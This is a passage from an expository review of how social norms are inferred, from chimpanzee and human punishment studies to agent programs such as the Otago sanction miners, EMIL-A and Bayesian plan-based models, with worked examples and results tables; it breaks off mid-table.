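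Chimpanzees do react to infanticide, but it is unclear what the reaction means. In *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide* (2015), Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues showed captive chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. Comparison videos showed chimpanzees cracking nuts, chimpanzees hunting a monkey, and adult males displaying or fighting. The viewers looked far longer at the attacks on the infant but did not generally become more agitated. The researchers suggested that chimpanzees may detect a norm violation among strangers but reserve their emotional response for their own group.

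The videos of hunting and fighting make it unlikely that the viewers were interested only in violence. But a long look could also reflect surprise at something rare, which, in the terms used for people, would show an empirical expectation rather than a normative one. The lack of agitation is consistent with the researchers' proposal, but equally consistent with the viewers merely finding the attack strange. A study of attacks within the viewers' own group could help separate these explanations, but staging such attacks would be unethical.

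Evan Westra, Kristin Andrews and colleagues (*In Search of Animal Normativity*, 2024) propose that researchers look for normative regularities in animals rather than the mental abilities a norm might require. They define a normative regularity as a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community. They observe that sceptics disagree about which mental abilities are required, so nobody knows what would count as finding a norm in an animal. Research on animal culture made progress after a similar change, when scientists stopped arguing about the psychology behind culture and began to record which groups did what.

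The proposal gives field researchers something to look for, but it depends heavily on what "socially" means. A dominant male who bites anyone that touches his food also maintains a pattern of conformity, and his bites may be no more normative than the waiter's shouts. Critics such as Marco Schmidt and Hannes Rakoczy therefore think a norm also involves a general attitude about how anyone ought to act in a situation, and that human children show this attitude when they protest on behalf of others.

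*No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), by Katrin Riedl and colleagues, reports the experiment that most helps the critics. A chimpanzee could make a thief's food drop out of reach. Dominant chimpanzees did so when the thief had taken food from them, but not when it had taken food from another chimpanzee, even a relative. Defenders of animal norms can point to captive chimpanzees that sometimes step into others' fights without taking sides. These chimpanzees may be enforcing a norm, or they may just dislike living with fights.

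An observer can reasonably use Westra and Andrews's definition to decide what to record, and the critics' demands to decide what to call it. The grass habit would not meet even the broader definition without evidence of social pressure. Infanticide is a better candidate, but an observer would have to see uninvolved chimpanzees treat attackers differently afterwards, whoever they were.

### Telling enforcement from grievance

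The dispute over chimpanzees is largely about third-party sanctions, which are sanctions by someone the behaviour did not harm. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied these in humans in *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004). In one game, a player decided how much money to share with another, who had no say. A third player, whose earnings did not depend on the decision, could pay to reduce the first player's earnings. Almost two-thirds of the third players punished unfair divisions, and the more unfair the division, the more they punished. In another game, up to about 60 per cent punished people who failed to cooperate.

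A customer who tells off a non-tipper is more informative than another shout from the waiter, because the customer gets nothing from the tip. Silence from other customers is much less informative. Fehr and Fischbacher found that people punish much more heavily when the offence has harmed them, and the subway passengers kept quiet even about norms that most of them presumably held. Third-party sanctions can also be insincere. The wine tasters who marked down the dissenter were pretending, even though he had done them no harm.

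An observer can also look at whom the reaction targets. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) says that sanctions are aimed less often at specific individuals than at people in a role, such as pedestrians or senators. A waiter who shouts only at his former brother-in-law probably has a personal grievance. If he shouts at many different customers who leave no tip, he is at least reacting to the lack of a tip, though he may be the only one who cares about it.

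Agreement among sanctioners therefore matters. Ten shouts from ten people who do not know one another are much better evidence of a norm than ten from one waiter, since ten people are unlikely to share a private grievance. The sanctioners should also agree about what is wrong. In the cities with the most antisocial punishment, some players paid to punish low contributors while others paid to punish high ones, so a player risked punishment whatever he contributed. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that an observer could give less weight to an agent that often signals against trustworthy members of the society, and more to one that signals against untrustworthy ones. This would reduce the influence of a malicious punisher, but the observer needs some idea of the norms to know whom to trust. Agreement can also come from imitation, since a customer who sees two others scold somebody may join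 in to look respectable.

The target's response to disapproval often shows whether both sides recognise a rule. Hart's account points to apologies and excuses, but some kinds of anger are also good evidence of a shared rule. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* describes a driver who hears a horn and thinks, in effect, "how dare you say I transgressed". This driver denies breaking the rule but not that the rule exists. A driver who instead asks what business it is of anyone else's gives the observer more reason to doubt that both sides recognise a rule.

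Obedience without any apology is weaker evidence, because people also give way to bullies. In 15 of the 16 cities, low contributors who were punished gave more in the next round, and the increase was significant in 11. They may have felt ashamed, or they may have wanted to keep their tokens. The increase was smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment. Players there could not count on higher contributions to protect them from punishment, so they had less reason to change, whatever they thought of the punishment.

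People who hold a norm usually also have views about how it should be enforced. Sociologists call a norm that requires people to enforce another norm a metanorm, and Willer and colleagues cite experiments by Christine Horne in which people sanctioned others for how they had sanctioned someone. For a newcomer, the most useful reactions are those to a sanction that seems unjustified. For example, a waiter might shout at a customer for leaving no tip, and other customers might show him the tip under the saucer and tell him to apologise. They have no money at stake, so their rebuke is better evidence of a tipping norm than his shout.

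If bystanders rebuke a waiter for shouting at a man who really has left no tip, the newcomer should listen to what they say. "He doesn't have to tip you" is strong evidence against a tipping norm, but "There's no need to shout" is not, because the speaker may agree that the man should have tipped and think only that the waiter should have raised it quietly.

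## Programs that recognise norms from sanctions and from statements

When a bystander tells a waiter "He doesn't have to tip you", a newcomer hears both a rebuke and a statement of the rule. The first programs for identifying norms started from one or the other kind of evidence. At the University of Otago, Savarimuthu and colleagues built agents that look for a norm when they see a sanction. In Rome, Conte, Andrighetto and others built EMIL-A, an agent that looks for a norm when somebody says "must". Both date from roughly 2007 to 2013 and are now part of the field's history. The Otago agents forget a norm that everybody obeys, while EMIL-A may never confirm one that most people break.

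### Starting from a shout

The Otago design runs inside a single agent. The agent records each event it sees, such as "A drops litter", in an event store, and copies signalling actions such as yells and head-shakes into a separate store for special events. It also keeps two lists of norms: personal norms, which are its own standards and which other agents may not share, and group norms, which it has inferred from the society around it.

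After a special event, the agent checks both lists for a norm that explains it. If it finds none, it can search its recent memory for candidate norms, either immediately or at its next regular check. It then asks a neighbour whether the most likely candidate is a local norm. If the neighbour says yes, the agent adds the candidate to the group norms. If the neighbour says no, the agent tries the next candidate. If the neighbour doesn't know, the agent asks somebody else or keeps watching.

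Each agent can adjust several settings as it runs. The history length is how much of the past it remembers, and the window size is how many events before a sanction it examines. The threshold is the share of cases in which a pattern must appear before the agent treats it as a candidate norm. An agent that finds nothing can lower its threshold or lengthen its history, while one in a stable society can search less often to reduce computation.

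### Littering in the park

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives an example in which agents in a park can eat, litter or move. An observer has collected ten episodes, each made up of the three events before a shout.

| Events before the shout | Number of episodes |
|---|---|
| eat, litter, eat | 3 |
| eat, litter, move | 2 |
| litter, eat, litter | 2 |
| move, eat, litter | 2 |
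| eat, eat, litter | 1 |

The algorithm first counts the episodes that contain each action. Eating and littering appear in all ten, and moving appears in four, so a threshold of 50 per cent removes moving. It then combines the remaining actions into pairs. It also pairs each action with itself, because people in a park might be punished only if they litter twice. Eating and then littering occurs in all ten episodes, and littering and then eating occurs in five. Eating twice in a row occurs once, and littering twice in a row never does. No sequence of three reaches the threshold.

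That leaves four candidates: eating, littering, eating and then littering, and littering and then eating. Raising the threshold to 100 per cent removes only the last. After seeing ten agents shouted at, the observer still can't tell whether the park forbids littering or eating, because everyone who littered had also eaten.

The observer's event store could help, since it also contains agents that ate, put their rubbish in a bin and heard no shout. But the prohibition algorithm uses only episodes that ended in a sanction, so it measures how often an action came before a shout and not how often a shout followed the action. Suppose that 50 visitors ate, 20 of them littered, and 10 of the litterers heard a shout. Half of the litterers were then shouted at, but only a fifth of the eaters. Comparing these rates would point to littering as the likelier prohibited action before the observer had asked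 anybody a question.

In the Otago design, the observer relies on its neighbours to confirm whether each candidate is a norm. For example, it asks whether the park forbids eating, hears that it doesn't, and then asks about littering. After a yes, it continues through its list in case the park has other norms. Starting from candidates gives the observer some protection against liars, since an invented rule about hats will not match anything on the list, but a neighbour can still lie about a listed candidate such as eating.

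The researchers tested the design on 100 agents. Fifty never littered, 46 littered, and 4 punished littering. Each agent remembered 20 time steps and searched for norms every 5. With a window of three events, one agent found seven candidate norms at a threshold of 25 per cent, five at 50 per cent, and three, still including eating, at 100 per cent.

In a sample run, all the agents had identified the norm by iteration 91 when only punishers could confirm it. When any agent that already had the norm could confirm it, they needed 7 iterations. The researchers compare the faster method with human societies, where people who have been punished, or have heard of someone who was, also pass on a norm.

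The speed is less reassuring for a newcomer who wants to check a suspected norm. This park began with no norm against littering, only four agents that personally objected to it. A few iterations later, a newcomer could have asked ten agents and heard ten confirmations that all went back to those four. The answers would not be independent evidence, although the park may have had a norm by then, since everyone believed in one. If the four had objected to eating instead, the agents would have confirmed a norm against eating in the same way.

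### The tip that is not in the record

Obligations require a different search, because the offence is something an agent did not do. Here is an invented log from a restaurant where Carla and Dan have bought takeaway coffee.

| Customer | Events | Waiter's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | orders, eats, pays, leaves | Shouts after her |
| Ben | orders, eats, pays, tips, leaves | None |
| Carla | orders, pays, leaves | Shouts after her |
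| Dan | orders, pays, tips, leaves | None |
| Eva | orders, waits | None |

If the observer ran the prohibition algorithm on the last three events before each shout, it would find that both women had paid and left, and would have to consider whether the restaurant forbids customers to pay. Neither Ana's nor Carla's record includes a tip, but the records also lack singing, bowing and countless other things that the women did not do. To narrow these down, the observer has to look at the customers whom the waiter left alone.

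Savarimuthu and colleagues built this comparison into their Obligation Norm Inference algorithm. On this log, with a window of three events, it works as follows:

1. It separates the episodes that contain a sanction (Ana and Carla) from those that do not (Ben, Dan and Eva).
2. It finds the patterns that the sanctioned episodes share: paying, leaving, and paying and then leaving.
3. It takes one of these patterns, such as paying and then leaving, and selects the unsanctioned episodes that contain it, even if something else happened in between. This selects Ben and Dan, since Eva has not paid yet.
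4. It looks for longer sequences that the selected episodes share. Ben and Dan both paid, tipped and left, so the algorithm proposes an obligation to tip after paying.

The agent then asks a neighbour whether the candidate is a norm, as it does in the park. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* recommends that an agent looking for both kinds of norm start with obligations, to avoid inferring false prohibitions. Once the agent knows about the tipping norm, it can explain the shouts at Ana and Carla without suspecting that paying is forbidden.

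In this log, the waiter shouts at every customer who fails to tip. The algorithm works less well on the café of 100 customers, where the waiter did not shout at 90 people, 60 of whom had tipped. It treats the 30 non-tippers whom the waiter ignored as if they had done nothing wrong. If all 90 paid before leaving, the sequence of paying, tipping and leaving appears in only 67 per cent of the unsanctioned episodes. Savarimuthu and colleagues set the threshold for this step at 80 per cent in one experiment, and at that threshold the algorithm would have missed the café's norm.

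With a lower threshold, the algorithm would find the norm but also admit more false candidates. It has one threshold for patterns in the sanctioned episodes and another for the longer sequences in the unsanctioned ones. In a simulated restaurant, it produced 9 candidates with both thresholds at 100 per cent and 57 with both at 50 per cent. Having to ask neighbours about 57 possible rules is not much better for an agent than asking them for all the rules.

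The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and 4 waiters who sanctioned some of the non-tippers. An agent found the norm sooner if it could see further or remember more, and it also did better with a larger window. The table shows how often tipping was the only candidate in 20 searches at each window size.

| Events examined before a sanction | Searches in which tipping was the only candidate |
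|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 85% |

With a window of one event, the agent found tipping alongside other candidates in another 65 per cent of its searches and missed it in the remaining 30 per cent. Widening the window beyond five events did not improve the results further, because a customer in this restaurant could do at most five things before a shout: arrive, order, eat, pay and leave. An agent that always remembered just five time steps needed 99 searches to find the norm, while one that could extend its memory needed 28.

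These results depend on the restaurant's agents having only eight possible actions, none of which is thanking the waiter or pushing in a chair. In a real restaurant, most people who tip may also say goodbye, and some who leave without tipping may not. Saying goodbye could then become a candidate obligation for the same reason as tipping, and the observer would again need a neighbour's help to distinguish the habit from the norm.

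The waiters were also the only agents that sanctioned anyone. The algorithm treats a shout from a waiter who has lost money the same as one from another customer. The researchers suggested letting customers who tip sanction those who don't, and expected this to make the norm spread faster. It would also give observers third-party sanctions as evidence.

### When everybody obeys

Norms change, so the Otago agents re-examine their group norms at intervals. If an agent finds no sanctions to support a norm when it searches again, it deletes the norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues tested this in the restaurant by stopping the waiters from punishing anyone between iterations 300 and 600. Agents began dropping the tipping norm at about iteration 400, and none had it by iteration 500. After the waiters resumed punishing, some agents had found the norm again by iteration 700, and all had by iteration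 850.

The park agents behaved similarly when punishers moved away. In one of four neighbouring parks, an agent that punished eating left at about iteration 440, and one that punished littering left at about 463. By iteration 560, no agent in that park believed in either norm. Some agents had dropped the norms after checking them. Others had moved out, and the newcomers who replaced them had never known the norms.

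In the restaurant, the agents were right to delete the norm, because non-tippers kept leaving without a tip and nobody objected. But punishers also have nothing to sanction when everyone complies. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges this and notes that an agent that has wrongly deleted a norm can relearn it after somebody sanctions it. That is tolerable if the agent only drops a paper cup in the meantime, but an agent that had forgotten a rule against digging up graves would do much more harm.

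In another of the park experiments, agents could choose between a park with punishers and one without, and they moved to whichever satisfied them more. Litterers lost satisfaction when they were punished, and the others lost it when they saw littering. By iteration 160, all the litterers had moved to the park without punishers, and by iteration 350, all the non-litterers were in the other park. After that, nobody was punished in either park, because the first had no punishers and the second, which had four, had no litterers. An agent that checked only for sanctions would conclude that neither park had a norm against littering.

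Counting breaches as well as sanctions would help the agent tell the parks apart. In the first park, it would see many agents litter without hearing a shout, which is evidence against a norm. In the second, it would see neither littering nor shouting and have no reason to change its mind. The sanction model of Cranefield and colleagues handles this correctly, because a step that complies with a norm leaves the odds of that norm unchanged.

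An observing agent may also record no sanctions because it missed them. A driver may receive a ticket two days after speeding, by which time the observer has forgotten the offence, and a lowered opinion of someone is invisible. The Otago researchers limited their design to immediate, visible sanctions, which they believed most social norms have.

Agents that move between societies do better if they remember norms from earlier visits. When agents in the park experiments kept a record of the norms of each society they left, an average of 77 per cent of the agents in a society knew its norm, compared with 47 per cent when they kept no record. A returning agent did not have to wait for a shout before asking whether the old norm still applied. The advantage disappears if the norms have changed in the meantime, or if there are so many societies that agents seldom return to one.

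### Starting from a "must"

EMIL-A is named after the European research project Emergence in the Loop. It implements Conte's view that a norm works by being recognised as one. In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte and Andrighetto (2010) argued that a norm spreads through a society only to the extent that it enters the members' minds, a process they called "immergence". EMIL-A therefore has a norm recognition module, which it uses to form beliefs about norms.

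In the module Cecconi and colleagues describe, each input specifies who acted or spoke, what action it concerns, its type, and who received it. The type determines what the module does with the input.

| Type of input | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that something is required, forbidden or permitted | "You must answer when asked" | Creates a candidate belief |
| Judgement of right and wrong | "It is impolite not to answer when asked" | Creates a candidate belief |
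| Plain assertion | "When asked, Paul answers" | Can support an existing candidate |
| Request | "Could you answer when asked?" | Can support an existing candidate |
| Behaviour | Paul answers | Can support an existing candidate |

A candidate belief stays in the agent's working memory and makes the agent pay attention to anything else about the same action. If further evidence passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and moves into long-term memory, which the designers call the normative board. If no more evidence arrives within a fixed time, the agent discards the candidate.

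Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and somebody tells an agent that people here must answer when asked. The agent then watches 20 people being asked something. If 12 of them answer, 60 per cent have complied, and the agent concludes that there is a norm. If only 6 answer, it does not, however often it has heard the rule.

Separate modules then decide whether to adopt the norm as a goal and whether to act on it. The agent ranks the norms on its board by salience, which measures how active each norm seems in the group. In the early simulations, salience could only increase. The researchers considered this a flaw because a few norms could become prominent enough to interfere too much with the agent's other decisions, and they planned to let unused beliefs fade. The early EMIL-A agents had the opposite problem to the Otago agents, which forgot norms too easily. In a later version, sanctions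 and compliance raise a norm's salience, while breaches, especially unpunished ones, lower it.

### Does EMIL-A just count heads?

Cranefield and colleagues describe EMIL as inferring norms from how common a behaviour is. If that were all it did, it would make the same mistake as the newcomer who thought the café required everyone to sit by the window.

Cecconi and colleagues, by contrast, write that a normative belief requires both a prescription and the corresponding behaviour. Nobody in the café has said that customers must sit by the window, so the 95 people who sit there would not create a candidate. Tipping would become a candidate as soon as somebody said "You must leave a tip here", and the 60 per cent of customers who tip would confirm it if the threshold was 60 per cent or lower.

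Cranefield and colleagues' description is still partly right, because prevalence determines which candidates survive. Cecconi and colleagues define the threshold as the percentage of the population that complies, but are less clear about whether anything else counts towards it. They say an agent can reach the threshold in several ways and also stores assertions and requests, but their only example is observed compliance. EMIL-A therefore seems to use statements to decide which behaviours to count.

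That rule keeps the agent from treating every habit as a norm, but it can also make the agent miss norms that people often break. In the imaginary town where many owners leave their dogs' mess, passers-by may say "You must pick that up" every day. With a threshold of 70 per cent and only half of the owners complying, EMIL-A would keep hearing this statement but never accept the norm. The Otago agents would have plenty of evidence in this town, since each neglected mess can provoke another glare.

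The threshold also determines whether EMIL-A can recognise a minority practice as a norm, and one value is unlikely to suit every society. With a threshold of 30 per cent, an agent can confirm a norm that 35 per cent of people follow, even if most people do something else that nobody has called obligatory. With a threshold above 50 per cent, it can confirm only what the majority does.

### Norm recognisers among imitators

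The Rome group mainly used EMIL-A to study how norm recognition affects a population. In simulations published in 2010, they compared agents that had the recognition module with imitators, which copied others. Agents moved between social settings, and only the norm recognisers settled on one behaviour. *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies* (Andrighetto and Cecconi, 2013) makes a similar comparison, between "norm detectives" and imitators of the majority, in a highly fragmented society.

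The likely explanation is that an imitator has no normative beliefs to take with it when it moves. It copies whatever behaviour is common in the new place, and that keeps changing because other imitators keep arriving. A norm recogniser keeps its normative beliefs when it moves and can pass them on to the agents it meets.

In *Normal = Normative?*, norm recognisers formed new norms regardless of which action was most frequent. Andrighetto and colleagues introduced a sudden barrier that stopped agents from moving between settings, which made it easier for new norms to form. One possible reason is that agents in an isolated group hear only each other, so a prescription that starts there has less competition from outside.

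This supports the group's main claim, that a norm can spread because people come to believe in it rather than because it is already common. The result is less surprising than it sounds, since the programmers built the agents to form such beliefs from prescriptions. A newcomer also wants to know whether a belief is correct, which is a separate question. When isolated agents start to believe in a new norm, they may be detecting an existing norm or inventing one. On Conte's theory, this distinction blurs once enough agents share the belief, but the first agent to hold it was not reporting a fact about the group.

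Cecconi and colleagues built a "three coloured world" in which agents move over a grid and paint the cell they stand on red, black or grey. Agents try to keep their colour from clashing with the cells around them and to match their neighbours. Norm recognisers can also have a third goal, which is to follow the most salient norm they know. They learn norms from messages such as "You must use grey". The model is a simplified EMIL-A in which norm recognition alone drives the agents' normative decisions.

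The clash between colours, which the researchers call interference, depends on the numbers of red, black and grey cells nearby, $R$, $B$ and $G$:

- Painting the cell red causes interference of $2B + 0.75G$.
- Painting it black causes interference of $2R + 0.75G$.
- Painting it grey causes interference of $0.75(R + B)$.

For example, if an agent can see four red cells, three black and two grey, red scores 7.5, black 9.5 and grey 5.25. Grey is the mildest choice in a mixed neighbourhood like this one. In an all-red neighbourhood, however, red scores zero and grey does not.

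The researchers ran each condition 30 times and averaged the results. Without norm recognisers, every world ended up in a single colour, which could be any of the three. With them, more cells were grey at the end, and some worlds finished with two colours, one of which was always grey. The number of these worlds rose steadily with the share of norm recognisers.

Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation can produce regularity, but not necessarily the most desirable kind. They suggest that grey could stand for behaviour that avoids conflict or does less damage to the environment, but acknowledge that any such reason for preferring grey comes from outside the model. By the model's measure, an all-red world is as free of interference as an all-grey one, while a world with two colours has some interference wherever they meet.

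This result is also the opposite of the earlier comparison, in which norm recognisers settled on one behaviour and imitators did not. But agents in the earlier world moved among separate settings, and in the coloured world the other agents were also trying to avoid interference. Together, the simulations show that norm recognition changes what a population does, but not that it generally makes behaviour more uniform or more varied.

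None of these experiments measured how accurately EMIL-A identifies norms. That would require a society with its own norms, a newcomer that did not know them, and a count of how many the newcomer identified correctly. The tests in the Otago restaurant came closer, because the programmers knew that the waiters were punishing people for not tipping and could check whether the agent discovered this.

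### Knowing what "must" means

EMIL-A can create a candidate only if it already recognises that "must" and "impolite" express a norm. This arguably assumes much of what a newcomer has to learn. The word "must" can also be used without expressing a norm. "You must try the soup" is a recommendation, "You must be tired" is a guess, and "You must turn left at the bank" gives directions. In the simulations, each message's format identified its type, so the agents never had to tell these uses apart.

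A defender can reply that an agent needs to learn the language of obligation only once. A traveller who speaks Portuguese can learn the rules of a hundred Portuguese cafés from what people say there, without knowing any of the rules beforehand. Understanding what "must" means is also different from knowing what one must do. The Otago agents similarly start with the ability to recognise sanctions. Neither program can help a newcomer that can't understand what the locals say or recognise their sanctions.

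The reply works less well for sentences that express only the speaker's wishes. A bully who says "You must give me your lunch money" uses the same word as a teacher who says "You must answer when asked." If most of his classmates hand over their money, EMIL-A also has the compliance it needs to confirm the candidate norm. Conte's theory excludes the bully's demand because it lacks a legitimate source, but the recognition steps described by Cecconi and colleagues don't test for legitimacy. The module records who issued the demand, which would help with such a test, but the agent would still have to work out whether the other pupils thought the bully was entitled to their money or were just afraid of him.

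## Inferring a norm from the behaviour of those who obey it

When every visitor to a park obeys the rule against littering, nobody shouts or needs to mention the rule. The Otago agents would delete such a norm, and EMIL-A would have no "must" to start from. But an observer can still notice that visitors carry sticky wrappers to a bin at the far gate when dropping them would be easier. An observer who knows what people want and how else they could have got it can look for the options they keep passing up.

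### The flight through London

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm, first presented at a workshop in 2013. The observer needs a plan library, which lists the ways agents can break a large task into smaller ones. For example, flying somewhere means buying a ticket, getting to the airport by bicycle, car or public transport, and taking the plane. Through plan recognition, the observer works back from a series of actions to the goal behind them, much as a parser works out which grammar rules produced a sentence. A planner then lists every other way the agent could have reached the same goal from the same starting point.

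In one example, a norm forbids travellers to pass through London. Suppose somebody flies from Aberdeen to Paris and changes planes in Amsterdam, though they could have gone through London. The basic algorithm assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so it concludes that stopping in Amsterdam is allowed and may be obligatory. London appears only in the plans the traveller did not use, so stopping there may be forbidden. The algorithm rules out the obligation once a later traveller makes the trip without stopping in Amsterdam, and rules out the prohibition once one passes through London.

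A single breach therefore removes a real norm for good. To avoid this, Oren and Meneguzzi proposed a version that counts how often behaviour fits each candidate norm and how often it conflicts, and keeps the candidates whose ratio exceeds a threshold. This version treats any action that nobody has performed as possibly prohibited, even if nobody has passed up a chance to perform it. In a village where nobody digs up graves, the observer would correctly suspect a rule against doing so, but it would also suspect a rule against every other action in the plan library that the villagers had never had occasion to perform.

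Oren and Meneguzzi tried an earlier version on a simulated road network. They report, without giving figures, that when every driver complied, it found the places and manoeuvres that the norms required or forbade. After only a few journeys, it also produced many false obligations. More journeys correct this, but not when agents have another reason to act alike. If everybody changes planes in Amsterdam because the ticket is cheapest, the algorithm will output an obligation to do so. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost, or a lack of alternatives, can produce such errors.

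A real prohibition can also lead an observer to infer one that doesn't exist. If a norm forbids people to use the only two roads into a village, the observer sees nobody in the village and infers that entering it is forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this error harmless in practice, since an agent that obeys the real norm cannot get there anyway. The error would matter if a newcomer started rebuking people who reached the village some other way.

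### What ten detours are worth

Cranefield and colleagues, including Oren and Meneguzzi, replaced the counts with probabilities. Their model multiplies the evidence from sanctions by the evidence from the routes that agents choose. It assumes that an agent lists all its plans for reaching a goal. If the agent decides to comply with the norm, it discards the plans that would break the norm and picks one of the rest at random. Otherwise, it picks from the full list.

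In slightly simplified notation, the probability of an observed path is

$p(o \mid n, g, P) = p_{comp}\,\dfrac{W(C_n \cap M_o)}{W(C_n)} + (1 - p_{comp})\,\dfrac{W(M_o)}{W(A)}$.

The symbols have these meanings:

- $o$ is the observed path, which may be part of a longer journey.
- $n$ is the candidate norm.
- $g$ is the agent's goal, meaning its starting point and destination.
- $P$ is the set of plans available to the agents.
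- $A$ contains all the plans in $P$ that achieve $g$.
- $C_n$ contains the plans in $A$ that comply with $n$.
- $M_o$ contains the plans in $A$ that include the path $o$.
- $W$ is the total weight of a set of plans. A plan has more weight if agents are more likely to choose it, for instance because it is cheap.
- $p_{comp}$ is the probability that an agent decides to comply.

If there are no norms, the probability is just $W(M_o)/W(A)$. Dividing the formula by this gives the factor by which a journey changes the odds of the norm relative to "no norms". For a complete route that breaks the norm, the factor is $1 - p_{comp}$. For one that complies, it is

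$\dfrac{p_{comp}}{s} + (1 - p_{comp})$,

where $s$ is the share of agents who would have complied even if there were no norm.

A hypothetical town has four equally good routes from the station to the market, two of which pass through a square, b. Ten people walk to the market, and all avoid b. With $p_{comp}$ at 0.99 and $s$ at 0.5, each walk multiplies the odds of a prohibition on entering b by 1.99, and all ten together multiply them by about 970. Without a norm, ten walkers choosing routes at random would all avoid b about once in a thousand times.

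If the routes through b are so slow that only 5 per cent of people would take them without a prohibition, $s$ is 0.95 and each walk multiplies the odds by only 1.05. Ten walks then give a factor of about 1.7, and the observer would need about 136 walks to match the earlier 970. The walkers behave the same way in both cases, so the inference depends on knowing what agents would do without the norm. An observer who did not know that the routes were slow would be almost certain of a prohibition on very weak evidence.

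A steep hill, a bad smell or an unfriendly dog could also keep people out of the square. The weights can in principle allow for all of these, but somebody has to supply the weights. The model also treats every journey as a separate choice. If the ten walkers were tourists following a guide, only the guide chose the route, so the observer has learned about as much as from one walk.

The observer must also set $p_{comp}$ sensibly. At 0.99, each walk through b divides the odds by 100, so two outweigh the ten detours. At 0.7, each detour multiplies the odds by 1.7 and each walk through b multiplies them by 0.3, so ten detours and two walks through b still favour the norm by about 18 to 1. An observer who expects near-perfect obedience will give up real norms too easily, though not as easily as Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm.

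A prohibition on b is also easier to identify if the people who avoid b take different routes. Suppose one of the other routes passes through c and the other through d. If all ten walkers go through c, the odds of an obligation to pass through c rise by a factor of about 970,000, far more than the odds of a prohibition on b. If five go through c and five through d, that obligation becomes very unlikely. In some towns, the observer can never tell the two norms apart. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a journey with only two possible routes, where forbidding one has the same effect as requiring the other.

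When every route to the market passes through b, anyone who obeys the prohibition has to stay at home. The model assumes this and treats every completed walk as a decision not to comply. An observer who records only completed walks will therefore see only violations and miss the people the norm kept at home.

### Tests on a network of 35 places

Cranefield and colleagues tested the model on a random network of 35 nodes, with seven norms about which nodes agents had to visit or avoid. Some norms applied only after an agent had reached a particular node. An observing agent watched others travel, ranked the candidate norms by their odds and obeyed the top-ranked ones. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

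The evaluation measured the agent's behaviour rather than its list of norms. Precision was the percentage of its planned journeys that complied with the real norms, so an agent that had missed some norms would have low precision. Recall was the percentage of permitted journeys that the agent allowed itself, so an agent that had inferred prohibitions that did not exist would have low recall.

The researchers compared the model with the Otago group's data mining, which searches for patterns before sanctions, and with the threshold version of Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm. The table gives precision and recall, in per cent, after 20 observations with visible sanctions.

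| Chance that a traveller disregards the norms | Bayesian model | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Bayesian model clearly did better than its rivals, which inferred so many restrictions that they usually ruled out every permitted journey. The plan-recognition agent, for example, had 25 to 27 norms on average by this point. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be uneven, because they wrote the norms in the language of their own method. They think the comparison is still valid because they scored behaviour, not the wording of the norms.

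The model's scores are more mixed than the comparison suggests. With 1 per cent violations, its recall rose from 43 per cent after one observation to 96 per cent after twenty, but its precision rose only from 63 to 65 per cent. Watching more journeys stopped the agent from avoiding permitted routes, but about a third of the journeys it planned still broke a real norm. The results do not include an agent that ignored the norms altogether, so it is hard to say how much of the 65 per cent came from learning. Cranefield and colleagues had reported higher figures in a 2015 abstract of the work. At low rates of violation, their agent complied at least 70 per cent of the time when there were many norms, and up to 99 per cent when there were few.

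In the bottom row of the table, travellers choose their routes as if there were no norms, so whatever the agent learned there must have come from the sanctions. In a longer experiment with 30 per cent violations, seeing sanctions improved the agent's precision but lowered its recall, possibly because it mistook unrelated punishments for signs of a norm.

The simulation also generated the travellers' journeys in the way the observer assumed, by picking at random among equally weighted plans. No traveller chose a route because they disliked hills or were copying a friend. The experiments therefore show that the method works reasonably well when its assumptions about the agents are right, but they give little evidence of how well it would handle the slow routes in the example above.

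The results also don't show that the agent can tell a society with norms from one without. The agent obeyed the top-ranked candidates even when "no norms" was more likely than any of them. In the comparison, it almost always followed 18 norms, although the researchers had set only seven. The same procedure would have led it to obey 18 in a society with no norms. Cranefield and colleagues call this policy conservative and mention that the agent could instead follow only norms that are more likely than "no norms". They did not test this alternative, which would depend on the odds the agent started with.

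*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) describes a search that can return "no norm" as an answer and doesn't need every candidate listed in advance. The observer watches a simulated robot arm clear coloured blocks from part of a table, and tries to work out a rule about where the blocks must go. The observer starts with a random rule, repeatedly replaces parts of it with new random parts, and tends to keep the changes that explain the robot's behaviour better. Longer rules start with lower probabilities, which discourages unnecessary clauses. The search found the right norm in the experiments, but the observer knew how often the robot disobeyed, which a newcomer would have to estimate.

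### Wanting to and having to

Someone who takes the trouble to return a cafeteria tray may feel obliged to, or may simply like to leave things tidy. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Zhi-Xuan Tan and Desmond Ong propose that people separate these explanations by treating desires as personal and norms as shared. One returned tray fits either explanation, but if every diner returns theirs, a shared norm is a simpler explanation than all of them happening to like tidiness.

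Suppose that 20 per cent of diners would return their trays for their own reasons, and 90 per cent would do so if there were a norm. Each returned tray then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 4.5, so six returned trays multiply them by about 8,300. This calculation holds only if the diners' private reasons are independent. If the cafeteria refunds a deposit on each tray, all six diners may have returned theirs for the money.

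Tan and Ong tested five accounts of how ordinary people infer norms from behaviour. They told 200 Americans two stories, one about returning a tray and one about littering. In each, one person could comply with a norm, and another saw any failure to comply and could object. Some participants estimated how likely people were to want and do things with and without a norm, and the researchers used these estimates to set the probabilities in their models. They then compared the models with the judgements of other participants, who inferred norms and desires from what the characters did. The table gives the correlations.

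| What the model assumes | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
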